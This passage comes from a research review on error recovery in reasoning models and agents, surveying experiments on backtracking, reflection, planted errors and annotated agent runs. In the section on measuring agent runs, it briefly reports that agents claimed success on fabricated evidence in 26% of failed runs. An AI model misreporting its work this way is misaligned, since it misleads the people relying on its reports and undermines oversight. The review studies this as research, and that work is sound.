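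All these examples were about Countdown, so they could have taught Llama something about the game. In a final experiment, Gandhi and colleagues selected general mathematical web pages that displayed the behaviours, which are uncommon even in such text. They had a model rewrite the pages as questions, thoughts and answers, and trained Llama further on 8.3 million tokens of the rewritten text. After reinforcement learning on Countdown, Llama again matched Qwen. A version trained on the same amount of mathematical text without the behaviours improved little. This is encouraging for the larger argument because a habit Llama picked up from general mathematics helped it in a game, although it still needed reinforcement learning on the game itself.

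The experiments show that a model's starting behaviours can determine how much it gains from training, at least in small models on a game that consists largely of trial and error. In mathematics, knowledge matters as well. In *S2R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) taught several models to verify and correct their own solutions with 3,000 to 5,000 examples each, and then used reinforcement learning. Training on the examples alone raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, from 51.0% to 81.6% on a standard set of 500 problems. Llama-3.1-8B started at almost the same level, 48.0%, but reached only 49.6% after the examples and 55.0% after reinforcement learning. Teaching both models to check their work did not bring them to the same level this time, perhaps because a model can't correct mistakes in mathematics it doesn't know.

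### How many wrong turns to show

If examples of backtracking help, how many wrong turns should they contain? For *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, researchers generated puzzle solutions with a fixed number of mistakes, each followed by a return to the last good decision. They trained models on these solutions and then applied reinforcement learning. The puzzles were Countdown, Sudoku and Arc-1D, in which the solver has to work out the rule that changes one row of coloured cells into another. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a version of Qwen trained to follow instructions, ended up with these accuracies:

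| Backtracks in each example | Arc-1D | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1% | 38.9% | 14.4% |
| One | 86.9% | 69.7% | 0.0% |
| Two (Sudoku: five) | 86.1% | 60.8% | 28.9% |
| Three (Sudoku: ten) | 84.8% | 32.4% | 0.0% |

A larger Qwen model and a Llama model also did best when trained on examples with no backtracks for Arc-1D and one for Countdown, and they needed five or ten for Sudoku. The researchers conclude that harder problems call for examples with more backtracking. Three puzzles are weak evidence for this rule, and the zero scores on Sudoku look more like failed training than a gradual effect of the number of backtracks. The results do show that more backtracking is not always better. On Countdown, the small Qwen model did worse after training on examples with three backtracks than on examples with none.

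Examples with wrong answers again worked about as well as correct ones on most tasks. But when the researchers paired each puzzle with the reasoning and answer for a different puzzle, reinforcement learning almost stopped working. In one output that looks like backtracking, a model trained this way writes "Wait", returns to step 2, and writes that 933 matches the problem. It then submits an expression that equals −1,377.

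The same researchers also tried reinforcement learning without examples, and on most of their eight tasks it produced solutions with no backtracking. On one task, finding the rule behind changes to lists, answers became shorter as training went on. The advantage formula predicts this, since training strengthens a check only where checking helps the model reach the right answer.

Countdown was the exception, because the model learned a rough kind of backtracking there. Its accuracy on the game rose from 0.4% to 47.9%. The same model's accuracy fell from 25.4% to 14.3% on logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and from 28.6% to 22.1% on puzzles about rotating a coloured cube, though it improved slightly on a few other tasks. So a model can learn to backtrack in one puzzle and get worse at another, even with no agents or tools involved.

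### Why polished solutions are not enough

Textbook solutions rarely include wrong turns. In *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, Wei and Kim (2026) prove how much this omission can matter for a model searching a kind of maze. W corridors lead away from a fork, and the goal is at the end of one of them. Each corridor has K sections in a row, and in each section L parallel passages connect the same two points. The model does not know which corridor leads to the goal, and it chooses each move based only on the passage it has just come through. Before any further training, it picks at random from the passages open to it.

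A model trained to imitate the shortest routes to the goal learns to always go forward. It doesn't learn how to go back, because the shortest routes never include backtracking. After reaching a dead end, it still picks at random, and at one point in each section only one of L + 1 openings leads further back. Any other choice sends it forward again, all the way to the dead end. The expected search time grows in proportion to W × Lᴷ.

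Reinforcement learning that rewards reaching the goal and penalizes long routes exposes the model to its own failures. Wei and Kim prove that the model learns to keep backtracking once it has started, so the search time grows only in proportion to W × K. In their simulation, with 15 corridors, 15 sections and 5 passages per section, the trained model needed about 900 steps on average. The imitator's search time includes the factor Lᴷ, which is about 30 billion in this case.

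Imitation fails here because of the examples the model copies. If a fresh model learns from records of the successful searcher, including its wrong turns, its search time also grows only as W × K. This agrees with the Countdown experiments, in which examples of backtracking prepared Llama for reinforcement learning. A program can also reduce the original imitator's search time to the order of W × K × L by stopping it from using the same passage twice in the same direction. An agent's harness could keep a similar record of what the agent has already tried, which would make up for much of what the model had failed to learn.

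The maze leaves out much of the difficulty of error recovery, because the model never has to judge whether it has gone wrong; it continues until it reaches a dead end. The proof therefore covers only the repair part of the detection-and-repair formula.

### When to give up, and where to resume

Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Fail, Recover*, studied that judgement more closely. Their models could continue, finish, or backtrack to a numbered earlier step. An exact checker identified where a model's attempts had failed, and the researchers turned these failures into examples of when to backtrack and how far. (They then trained the models to imitate the examples, without reinforcement learning.)

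In one test that resembles an agent's situation, the model moves through a network of points, is shown only the moves available from its current position, and has to reach a goal while avoiding a failure point. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, succeeded 3.8% of the time after training on correct routes alone and 76.5% of the time after training that included failed routes. Unlike many agents, the model could return to an earlier position without penalty.

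Beresnev and colleagues also graded each backtrack. A valid backtrack names an earlier step, a correct one leaves a wrong path for a sound step, and a perfect one returns to the last sound step before the mistake. In the Countdown puzzle above, suppose the solver computes 30 − 25 = 5 and then 5 × 4 = 20, but 20 and the remaining 3 can't make 32. Going back to 5 is perfect, while going back to the original four numbers is correct but discards a sound step.

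In Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about restacking blocks, an untrained Qwen3-4B model backtracked about 114 times per problem, mostly in valid form, but solved no problems. After training on failed attempts, it backtracked about 4.5 times per problem and solved 50%, compared with 29% after training on correct solutions alone. Only 14% of its backtracks were perfect. The model trained on failures solved nearly 700 problems that the others could not, and backtracking helped with just over 11% of these. On most of the rest, it had apparently learned to choose better steps, which prevents errors rather than recovering from them.

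On small Sudoku puzzles, extra training on failed attempts improved the model's backtracks but usually lowered the share of puzzles it solved. A short note about the failure did help. The software added it after deleting the abandoned attempt from the model's context. Without the note, the model could make the same mistake again.

Beresnev and colleagues conclude that a model learns to produce a valid backtrack more easily than it learns when to abandon a branch and where to resume. Their models had at most four billion parameters, and the leading models of 2026 may be far better at making those two decisions. But we can't confirm that from a rise in the number of "wait"s or returns to an earlier step, because the untrained Blocksworld model had the highest count.

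Premise 1 therefore holds more narrowly than it is worded. Reasoning training amplifies checking and backtracking that a model already does at least occasionally, on problems with checkable answers where these behaviours help. Agent work often doesn't meet those conditions. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that slow evaluations had kept the company from applying reinforcement learning to software engineering on a large scale, and that R1 was not hugely better at it than DeepSeek's ordinary model, despite its gains in mathematics. This shows that a model can learn to check its mathematics without becoming much better at fixing software, but it is weak evidence about current agents, because R1 was an early reasoning model and could not use tools.

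## Telling real corrections from apparent ones

A model that writes "wait" may then fix a mistake, confirm its existing answer, or abandon a correct one. Only the fixes help an agent complete longer runs, so a useful score has to distinguish between these outcomes.

### Scoring a reflection

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) developed such a score for mathematics in *First Try Matters*. A language model reads each chain of thought and marks every line that contains a candidate answer. The model only needs to recognise what quantity the problem asks for, not solve the problem. Human checkers agreed with 94% of the 426 marked answers they reviewed. A program then compares each candidate with the correct answer. The text between one candidate and the next counts as a reflection, and the two candidates determine its type.

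The following counts are invented, for 1,000 reflections by an imaginary model:

| Answer before and after | Reflections |
|---|---|
| Right, still right | 800 |
| Wrong, same wrong answer | 120 |
| Wrong, different wrong answer | 40 |
| Wrong, then right | 25 |
| Right, then wrong | 15 |

Of these reflections, 185 started from a wrong answer, and 25 of those (13.5%) corrected it. That percentage is the closest equivalent of dr, the share of errors repaired, in the detection-and-repair formula. The correction rate across all 1,000 reflections is only 2.5%, which makes reflection look almost useless, but that total includes 815 that started from a right answer and had nothing to fix.

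The counts give a rough split between detection and repair. The model changed its answer in 65 of the 185 wrong cases, so d is about 35%, and 25 of those 65 changes were successful, so r is about 38%. The split is rough because a model can suspect a mistake, look for it and settle on the same answer. The 15 right answers that the model changed to wrong ones are false alarms.

### Most reflections confirm the answer

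Kang and colleagues tested eight reasoning models, with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. Over 90% of reflections confirmed the previous answer, whether it was right or wrong. In most cases, less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

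These gains look larger as a share of the errors there were to fix. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues cut off the reasoning of one model, Qwen3-8B, as soon as a small detector found a candidate answer. Average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, so the later reflection had been reducing the error rate from 19.1% to 15.3%, or by a fifth. On the easiest set of problems, it removed more than half of the errors. Some of this difference may come from the detector stopping the model in the wrong place. But an agent that repaired a fifth of its errors could complete runs about 25% longer, a modest but real benefit.

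Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE* ("Forest of Errors"), compared the first full solution in a chain of thought with the alternatives the model worked out afterwards. After excluding cases where both were right, they found that the model went from a right solution to a wrong one 13–21% of the time and from a wrong solution to a right one at most 7.1% of the time. They conclude that the first solution is usually the best and that models should discard the others.

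Jiang and colleagues' data conflict with the cut-off experiment. They found almost three times as many changes for the worse as for the better for Qwen3-8B on the AIME 2025 competition. If those changes had carried over to the answers the model submitted, stopping it early should have raised its accuracy. But when Kang and colleagues stopped the same model early on the same competition, its accuracy fell from 70.8% to 65.0%. One possible explanation is that a model can work out a wrong alternative and still submit its first answer. The cut-off experiment is better evidence on whether reflection helps, because it measures the submitted answers directly. Jiang and colleagues' method raises accuracy while discarding later solutions, but it also intervenes in the first solution, so its results don't settle whether reflection helps.

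Human graders found a much higher rate than 2%. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) had graduates in the relevant subjects label 1,236 long chains of thought section by section. The graduates judged 30–40% of reflections valid, meaning that the reflection led to the right answer. That standard is easier to meet than turning a wrong answer into a right one. The researchers had also selected chains that were likely to contain errors, which gave the models more to fix.

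### Checks made on the way to an answer

Counts that start at the first candidate answer miss any corrections made before it. In the pen problem, the model checked its product and replaced 398 with 408 before it reached its only candidate answer, 399. The scoring method would record no reflections, although the answer would have been wrong without the check. An agent's useful checks will often come before any candidate answer, since it has to catch most of its mistakes long before the task is finished.

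The gap affects how to read the result in *First Try Matters* that is most important to the larger argument. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. In the smaller model, the accuracy of the first candidate answer rose by 7.7 points, while the contribution of later reflections grew by 0.1. In the larger one, the figures were 4.6 and 0.3. They conclude that the training mainly improves first attempts, not the quality of reflection. But a first answer can improve either because the model makes fewer mistakes or because it catches more of them before reaching that answer, and only the second explanation would support the claim about recovery.

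They also trained models to imitate chains of thought containing between one and six candidate answers, keeping the total amount of text the same. Going from one to six raised final accuracy by about 4 points, and nearly all of the gain was in the first answer. The models wrote no more before that first answer than they had previously. If the models had learned to check more along the way, that text would probably have been longer, so the result is weak evidence that they made fewer mistakes instead. It is weak because a check can be as short as a line, and because the experiment used imitation rather than reinforcement learning.

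Jiang and colleagues found that models reflect more within earlier solutions than within later ones. One Qwen model reflected 62.5% less often in its last solution than in its first, and its reflections became shallower and less complete. Counts that start after the first answer therefore leave out the part of the chain where reflection is most frequent and thorough.

They also inserted a prompt saying there was an error near the start of the reasoning. The model properly corrected the error 67% of the time during the first solution, but only about 5% of the time in later solutions. Most often it made what they call a fake correction, editing the text but continuing with the original faulty logic. This is worrying for agents, because even an accurate warning may come too late if the model has already built a lot on the error.

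Searching the whole chain of thought may not reveal much useful backtracking either. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for changes of strategy in over a million chains, collected while training small Qwen and Llama models with reinforcement learning. Such changes appeared in about 6.3% of chains and became no more common with training, and chains that contained them tended to be less accurate. But the training had raised accuracy in mathematics by only 4 to 8 points, so these models were still far less capable than DeepSeek-R1. The lower accuracy may also arise because models change strategy mostly when they are already struggling. When the researchers added a cue to reconsider to answers on which the model had been uncertain, accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems rose by 8.4 points. So these models could benefit from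 reconsidering, but they didn't do it well on their own.

Some corrections never appear in the text. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes inserting arithmetic errors into a model's written reasoning. The errors corrupt the intermediate conclusions, but the model often still gives the right final answer. Counting visible reflections would miss these recoveries.

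### Self-correction without outside help

Researchers had a similar debate before reasoning models existed. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled with intrinsic self-correction on reasoning problems and that their answers sometimes got worse. According to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), a later survey by Kamoi and colleagues found no study in which prompting a model for feedback on its own work had succeeded, except on tasks unusually well suited to self-correction.

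In 2023, models typically finished an answer before they were asked to review it. After reasoning training, a model can stop to correct itself in the middle of a calculation, before it commits to an answer. Some reasoning models are good at this, as the experiments with planted errors below show.

But the improvement does not automatically extend to work without a checkable answer. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models rewarded for final answers often judge obviously flawed mathematical proofs valid. When they asked their proof-writing model to produce a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separately trained verifier easily found errors. The model could improve a proof once the verifier had pointed out the problems, so its weakness was more in finding errors than in fixing them.

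DeepSeek fixed this by also rewarding the model for assessing its own proofs accurately. Proof quality has a weight of 0.76 in the reward, and the accuracy of the self-assessment has a weight of 0.24. A model that writes a worthless proof and correctly explains what is wrong with it receives 0.24, while one that calls the same proof perfect receives nothing. After this training, the model's proofs improved substantially when it could revise them several times. With a much larger search, it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Models can evidently learn to find faults in their own proofs, but DeepSeek had to train this skill directly. Much of an agent's work is like a proof in that there is no final number to check it against.

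Models can repeat an error even after it has been pointed out to them. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to invent trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, without copying known examples. Only 23% of the first attempts met the rules. The researchers told the models which questions had failed, had them explain why in writing, and let them try again. The success rate rose to 44%, but about 85% of the retries that failed broke the same rule as before. Models marketed for their reasoning did no better than the others. The grading was imperfect, as human and automatic graders agreed only moderately.

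### Do stronger models make deeper errors?

If stronger models make mostly subtle mistakes, better reasoning could even lower the share of errors that a model corrects. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, calls this the error depth hypothesis. Li gave 500 school mathematics problems to three models and asked each to review its wrong answers:

| Model | Wrong answers | Corrected | Still wrong, out of 500 |
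|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 5 (17%) | 25 |
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 45 (27%) | 123 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 43 (29%) | 105 |

The strongest model corrected the smallest share of its errors. About three quarters of its errors were in logic or in understanding the problem, compared with 38% for GPT-3.5, which mostly made calculation errors. Calculation errors are easier to find by rechecking than a misreading of the question.

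This evidence is thin because DeepSeek-Chat made 30 errors, so its true correction rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 35%, a range that includes the rates of the other two models. The models also classified their own errors, and none of the three was a reasoning model. But some effect of this kind is almost inevitable, because the easy errors disappear first as a model improves.

If the hypothesis is true, correction rates are not comparable between models that make different mistakes. It would not mean that stronger models are less reliable, because reliability depends on the rate of errors that remain, which is e(1 − dr) in the detection-and-repair formula. In Li's experiment, this rate was 5% for DeepSeek-Chat and 25% for GPT-3.5, although GPT-3.5 corrected a larger share of its errors.

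Claude 3 Haiku corrected 29% of its wrong answers but recognised only 10% as wrong when asked. It apparently solved some problems again from scratch and reached the right answer without noticing the error. An agent could redo a calculation this way, but it can't so easily redo a task after it has changed the files.

### Planting errors

To compare models fairly, researchers can give them the same errors. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, let a model write the first 100 tokens of a solution and had another model insert a mistake, such as a misplaced decimal point. The first model then continued as if it had written the mistake itself. In a second version, the beginning came from a different model. On school mathematics problems, four of the seven models reached the right answer this often:

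| Model | No planted error | Error in its own beginning | Error in another model's beginning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |
| QwQ 32B Preview (reasoning) | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 39.0% |

All four models solve these problems about equally well when left alone, so the differences in the other columns mostly reflect recovery. The two reasoning models recovered best from errors in their own text. But when another model had written the beginning, QwQ recovered less often than either of the two ordinary models. Silver and colleagues found that it started its usual self-checking only if the text so far was in a familiar style. R1 had no such difficulty. (On a harder set of problems, QwQ's lead in recovering from errors in its own text was much smaller.)

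Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, changed only who appears to have made the error. The same wrong answer or faulty solution appears either in the user's message or in the model's own response. Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (success rate with the error in the model's own response) / (success rate with the error in the user's message)

For instance, a model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average blind spot across 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%. These models had the knowledge to correct their errors, since they corrected the same errors when these seemed to be someone else's. The blind spot was small in reasoning models, and sometimes negative.

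The clearest comparison is within a single model, Qwen3-32B. It recovered from 4.5% of the errors planted in its own response with its long chain of thought switched off, and from 89.4% with it switched on. But adding the word "Wait" after the error raised the rate to 79.3% with the chain of thought still off, so a prompt to look again was enough for most of the improvement. This fits the view that reasoning training amplifies a skill that models already have. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) reports that the same trick worked on a model that had not finished pretraining.

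Planted errors make mistakes look easier to catch than they are. A misplaced decimal point, for example, is a mistake that a good model would rarely make and can easily spot. When Tsui presented models with mistakes that they had really made and left uncorrected, but attributed them to someone else, the models caught only 4–11% of them. So models probably miss most natural errors because they can't see them in anyone's work, not because they are reluctant to doubt their own.

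Longer wrong turns are much harder to escape. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted whole passages into the chains of thought of models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Some passages solved the problem incorrectly and others dealt with an unrelated question. The larger models recognised the unrelated passages almost perfectly when asked directly, but often continued them when they appeared in their own reasoning. In 29 of 30 failures that the researchers read, the model stopped to re-evaluate at least once, but only rechecked details of the wrong question. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped most with the incorrect solutions, but accuracy still reached at most about half its normal level.

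That failure resembles an agent drifting from its goal, because in both cases each local check succeeds while the overall effort is misdirected. It also shows that a model can be able to detect an error but fail to do so when it matters. Bigger models were no less prone to this failure, and after short unrelated passages the smallest model was right 1.3 times as often as the largest.

### Their own errors and other people's

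An agent has to handle both its own mistakes and errors from outside, such as false reports from other agents. The planted-error experiments suggest that a model without reasoning training would be more likely to notice outside errors than its own, and that reasoning training removes most of this difference.

The difference persists in some tests, though. He et al. found that DeepSeek-R1 was 36% worse at finding errors in its own chains of thought than in those of other reasoning models. The test used naturally occurring errors, and a model may overlook a mistake on review for the same reason it made it. *Cross-Context Review* proposes having the model review its work in a fresh session, where the work looks like someone else's. An agent's harness can arrange this without changing the model.

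QwQ had the opposite problem, coping worse with text that another model had written. But this text was inside QwQ's own chain of thought, where QwQ had to continue from it, rather than in a separate message that it could evaluate. Agents may face a similar problem when a harness replaces their earlier reasoning with a summary, or when one model takes over another's unfinished task.

Li and Goyal (2026), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested this ability in 15 reasoning models by interrupting each model's reasoning with a passage it had written about a different question, then measuring how often it still reached the right answer. On mathematics problems that every model could reliably solve, the average was 74.9%. Skill at mathematics did not predict recovery. AM-Thinking-32B, the best of the 15 on ordinary tests, recovered 33.4% of the time, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4%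 of the time. This is awkward for the behavioural claim, because recovery can vary widely between models even within mathematics, and a more capable model can recover far less often than a weaker one.

The training method seems to explain part of the difference. When Li and Goyal trained small models to imitate AM-Thinking's solutions, the small models inherited its poor recovery, even though the solutions contained no errors. They then trained these models with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems without planted distractions. Ordinary accuracy improved by 5–8%, while recovery improved by 15–29%, enough to catch up with models that had imitated better teachers. Li and Goyal suggest the same explanation as in Wei and Kim's maze, that reinforcement learning exposes a model to its own failures. This is the best evidence so far that rewarding answers can teach a model to recover from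 disruptions it never met in training. However, the models had at most 3 billion parameters, and they only had to return to a mathematics problem that was still available to them. They did not have to undo anything in the outside world.

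## Measuring error recovery in agent runs

To measure recovery in agents, researchers have to read through runs and mark where each one went wrong and what the agent did about it. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was looking for a flight. The mistake began at step 3, when the agent clicked on the browser's address bar instead of the departure city field, and at step 4 it typed "SEA" there. It recognised the problem at step 5 and repaired it at step 8 by reopening the airline's website to resume the search. Whether the agent then completed the task is a separate question.

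A recovery rate means little unless we know whether it counts mistakes the agent mentions, mistakes it repairs, or tasks it completes. An agent can repair a mistake without mentioning it, repair every mistake and still fail the task, or complete the task with a mistake left unrepaired.

Even the start of a mistake can be hard to find. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a GPT-5 agent that had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without printing anything. The agent assumed the command had worked and built the whole site in the wrong folder. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the repository, so an annotator who started from that message would date the mistake 21 steps too late. Across the 1,184 failed runs the paper examines, the median decisive error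 came at step 7 and the median first visible sign of trouble at about step 16. Annotators also need to read the run itself rather than rely on the agent's account, because in 26% of the failed runs the agent claimed success on fabricated evidence.

### Recovering a run or repairing an error

Rahman and colleagues studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, command-line work (which they call computer use) and biological data analysis. Human annotators looked for the first mistake in each run. A step counted as a mistake if it was a decision the agent committed to, was wrong on the evidence available at the time, and took the run off course. The annotators found such a mistake in 1,122 runs, and the agent still solved the task in 30.5% of these.

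In 38.5% of the runs with a first mistake, the agent never noticed it, according to language models that read the agent's later reasoning. When agents did notice, an error message was usually the reason, and they rarely noticed without one (the one run in seven mentioned earlier). Rahman and colleagues call their findings on recovery and noticing directional because they rest on smaller samples than the rest of the study.

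The 30.5% recovery rate depends heavily on which runs are counted. It excludes 588 failed runs in which annotators found no single decisive mistake, and counting those as unrecovered would lower the rate to about 20%. The rate also depends on the mix of tasks. Of the 1,122 runs counted, 829 were command-line tasks, and agents recovered in only 19% of those. Another 259 were software engineering tasks, and agents recovered in 72% of those. Weighting the two kinds of task equally would give a rate of about 45%.

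Duan and colleagues measured recovery for each error rather than each run, using ReInBench, their dataset of 1,403 errors from 1,259 runs in which agents used websites and desktop applications. They counted an error as recovered if the record showed that the agent had removed the error or the obstacle it created, whether or not it completed the task. By this measure, agents recovered from 54.8% of errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks, typically within two or three steps. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the agent showed no sign of having recognised the error. For instance, it might have switched back and forth between two product pages without learning anything new, then chosen the right product.

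The rate for desktop tasks is higher than Rahman and colleagues' 30.5% partly because the test is easier to pass. If an agent makes three errors, repairs two, and fails the task because of the third, Duan and colleagues would record two recoveries out of three, while Rahman and colleagues would record one run that did not recover. ReInBench also includes temporary detours, such as the switching between product pages, which may never have put the task at risk. The two studies also covered different tasks and mostly different models, so the difference in definition may not explain the whole gap.

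But differences in how recovery is defined can alone produce a gap this wide. In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), annotators marked every error in 50 failed runs, 381 in all. Each run had one critical error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. Agents later repaired 205 of the other 331 errors, or 61.9%. They therefore repaired at least 54% of all errors, almost exactly the rate for desktop tasks in ReInBench. Because every run failed, a measure based on the final outcome would put recovery at zero.

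| Source | What is counted | What counts as recovery | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Runs with a first mistake | The agent solves the task | 30.5% |
| Duan and colleagues, desktop | Errors | The error or its obstacle is gone | 54.8% |
| Duan and colleagues, web | Errors | The error or its obstacle is gone | 32.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Non-critical errors in failed runs | The agent repairs the error later | 61.9% |

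The threshold for calling something an error matters just as much. Zhao and colleagues found at least one error in 71% of successful runs. Rahman and colleagues found a first mistake in only 23% of successful command-line runs, although both studies used the Terminal-Bench tasks and many of the same models. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, did not label a mistake as an error if the agent recovered from it, but 36.9% of the successful runs in their collection still contained errors.

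The detection-and-repair formula assumes that every unrepaired error ruins the run, so none of these rates exactly matches its dr. The final outcome is closer to what a time horizon measures, but it also depends on how hard the rest of the task was. Counting individual errors measures recovery skill more directly, but includes errors that hardly mattered.

### Repaired errors and finished tasks

Duan and colleagues also compared error repair with task completion. Among 727 runs with errors, agents completed 60.0% of the tasks when they repaired every error, 18.0% when they repaired only some, and 20.6% when they repaired none. The partly repaired runs probably include more of the difficult tasks, since a run must contain at least two errors to be partly repaired. This may explain why their completion rate was no higher than that of runs with no repairs. Agents could finish some tasks without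 repairing their errors, while 40% of the fully repaired runs failed, either because the agents lacked some other ability or because the annotators had missed errors.

Recovery differed considerably between models. On shared tasks where all three desktop models made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 43.8% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 repaired 52.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model than 3.7, repaired 64.4%. Across all desktop runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 1.9 errors per run and left 1.05 unrepaired, while Sonnet 4.5 made about 1.0 and left 0.35 unrepaired. Errors per run fell by 48% and the share left unrepaired fell by 37%, so making fewer errors contributed slightly more to the improvement than repairing a larger share of them. The two models differ in far more than their reasoning, so we can't tell from this comparison what caused either change.

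After repairing one error, agents repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type in the same run, compared with 47.5% of later errors of a different type. The agents may have learned from the first repair, but some types of error are also easier to repair than others, and agents would more often repair both errors in a pair of those types.

A fairer comparison starts every model from the same failed runs. Letta, a company that builds agents, describes such a test in *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025). It collected Terminal-Bench runs that a weak model had failed and asked stronger models to take over. The average score was 11.2%, compared with 26.3% on the original benchmark. Part of that drop may reflect the choice of tasks, since the test kept only those the weak model had failed. The change in ranking is harder to explain this way. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from first place to third, while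 GPT-5, which had scored only 20.2% from a clean start, came first.

Letta also varied how much of the earlier run the new model received. The altered files alone lowered its score, adding a summary of the earlier actions lowered it further, and the full history lowered it most. This fits self-conditioning, although the mistakes in the context were another model's. The models tested are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents.

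### What the environment contributes

The contrast between software engineering and command-line work may be the most useful result in Rahman and colleagues' study. In software engineering, when reasoning, the agents missed the mistake 76% of the time, yet they solved 72% of those tasks. In command-line work, they usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19% of the tasks.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback from the environment. In software engineering, a failing test or a traceback (the report a program prints when it crashes) reveals the error, and a passing test confirms the repair. An agent can therefore keep changing its code until the tests pass, without ever writing that it had made a mistake. On the command line, an agent may see an error message but often gets no feedback on whether its fix was right.

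The published shares imply that when annotators found no first mistake, agents solved about 76% of the software tasks and about 50% of the command-line tasks, so the command-line tasks seem harder. Compared with those runs, success in runs with a first mistake was about 4 points lower for software tasks and about 31 points lower for command-line tasks. Difficulty alone would not obviously produce such different drops. Another possible explanation for the small drop in software tasks is that many of the first mistakes there were minor and later work would have overwritten them anyway.

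In both kinds of task, agents recovered about as often whether or not they noticed the mistake. Software agents recovered in 76% of runs either way. (The comparison seems to leave out some runs, since the overall rate was 72%.) Command-line agents recovered in 18% of runs when they noticed and 16% when they didn't. This suggests that teaching an agent to say "wait, that's wrong" more often would not be enough. Noticing could still help, though, because agents may mostly notice the serious mistakes, which are also the hardest to repair.

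All of this evidence comes from observing runs, where many factors vary together. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested the role of feedback by experiment. Six models worked on 24 tasks with simulated tools, such as a file system, a trading interface and a travel booking service. In most trials, the software introduced one fault at a chosen point. Some faults produced an explicit error, such as a timeout or a message that a tool was unavailable. Others made the tool return a plausible but wrong value, such as a number that was off by 20 to 60%.

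Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, 58.8% of trials with a wrong value, and 26.8% of trials in which the tool had worked correctly. If they would have reported problems at that last rate anyway, the faults themselves triggered detection about 88% of the time with an error message and 44% without one. Because the researcher chose the faults, this is much better evidence that error messages cause detection. The 44% is still far above one in seven, probably because some of the wrong values were obvious, such as a fuel level higher than the tank could hold. Planted errors also made mistakes look easier to catch in mathematics.

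Kraishan then told two of the models to check after every tool call whether the result was what they expected. Their detection of wrong values hardly changed, from 60.6% to 59.6%. The word "Wait" had worked far better in Tsui's experiments. Kraishan tested only one instruction on two models, but a prompt to look again may help less when the model is in the middle of a task and the error is in a tool's output.

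The experiment also shows a weakness in measuring recovery by results. In runs with a wrong value, agents left the simulated environment in the expected state almost as often as in runs with no fault (60.4% against 63.3%). They had often only read the value and passed it on to the user. This didn't change the environment, so a score based on its final state would miss the error.

Agents don't always respond correctly to an explicit error message. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) kept the content of an error message fixed and varied how the harness delivered it. When the fault was temporary and the agent only needed to retry, five of six small open models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases if the message stayed inside the tool's reply, and one of the five never did. Some of what looks like poor recovery may therefore depend on where the harness puts the message.

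*How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports an experiment in which simulated hardware faults corrupted a model's output, including its tool calls. Agents recovered from between 3.3% and 25.9% of malformed tool calls. Sometimes they looked at the environment again and saw that the change they had intended had not happened. In other cases they compared the call they had written with the tool's specification and found the mismatch. This second method closely resembles self-verification in mathematics, since the agent checks its own text against a rule it already has.

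Much of the recovery in these studies starts with a signal from the environment, which reasoning training on closed problems doesn't supply. A model that trains on mathematics gets no practice at interpreting a traceback, testing a repair, or suspecting that a command with no output did nothing. Programming problems come closer to providing this practice, but only if the model can run its code before submitting it.

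A modified form of the argument could still hold. If the environment detects errors, the agent has to work out what the signal means, and reasoning might help with that. Zhao and colleagues found that in 24% of failed runs, the agent detected that something was wrong but spent most of its remaining steps repairing the wrong problem. These runs accounted for 39% of all the steps that agents wasted after the point of no return. Better diagnosis would raise r, the share of detected errors that an agent repairs, even if d stayed the same.

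### Evidence that agents leave unused

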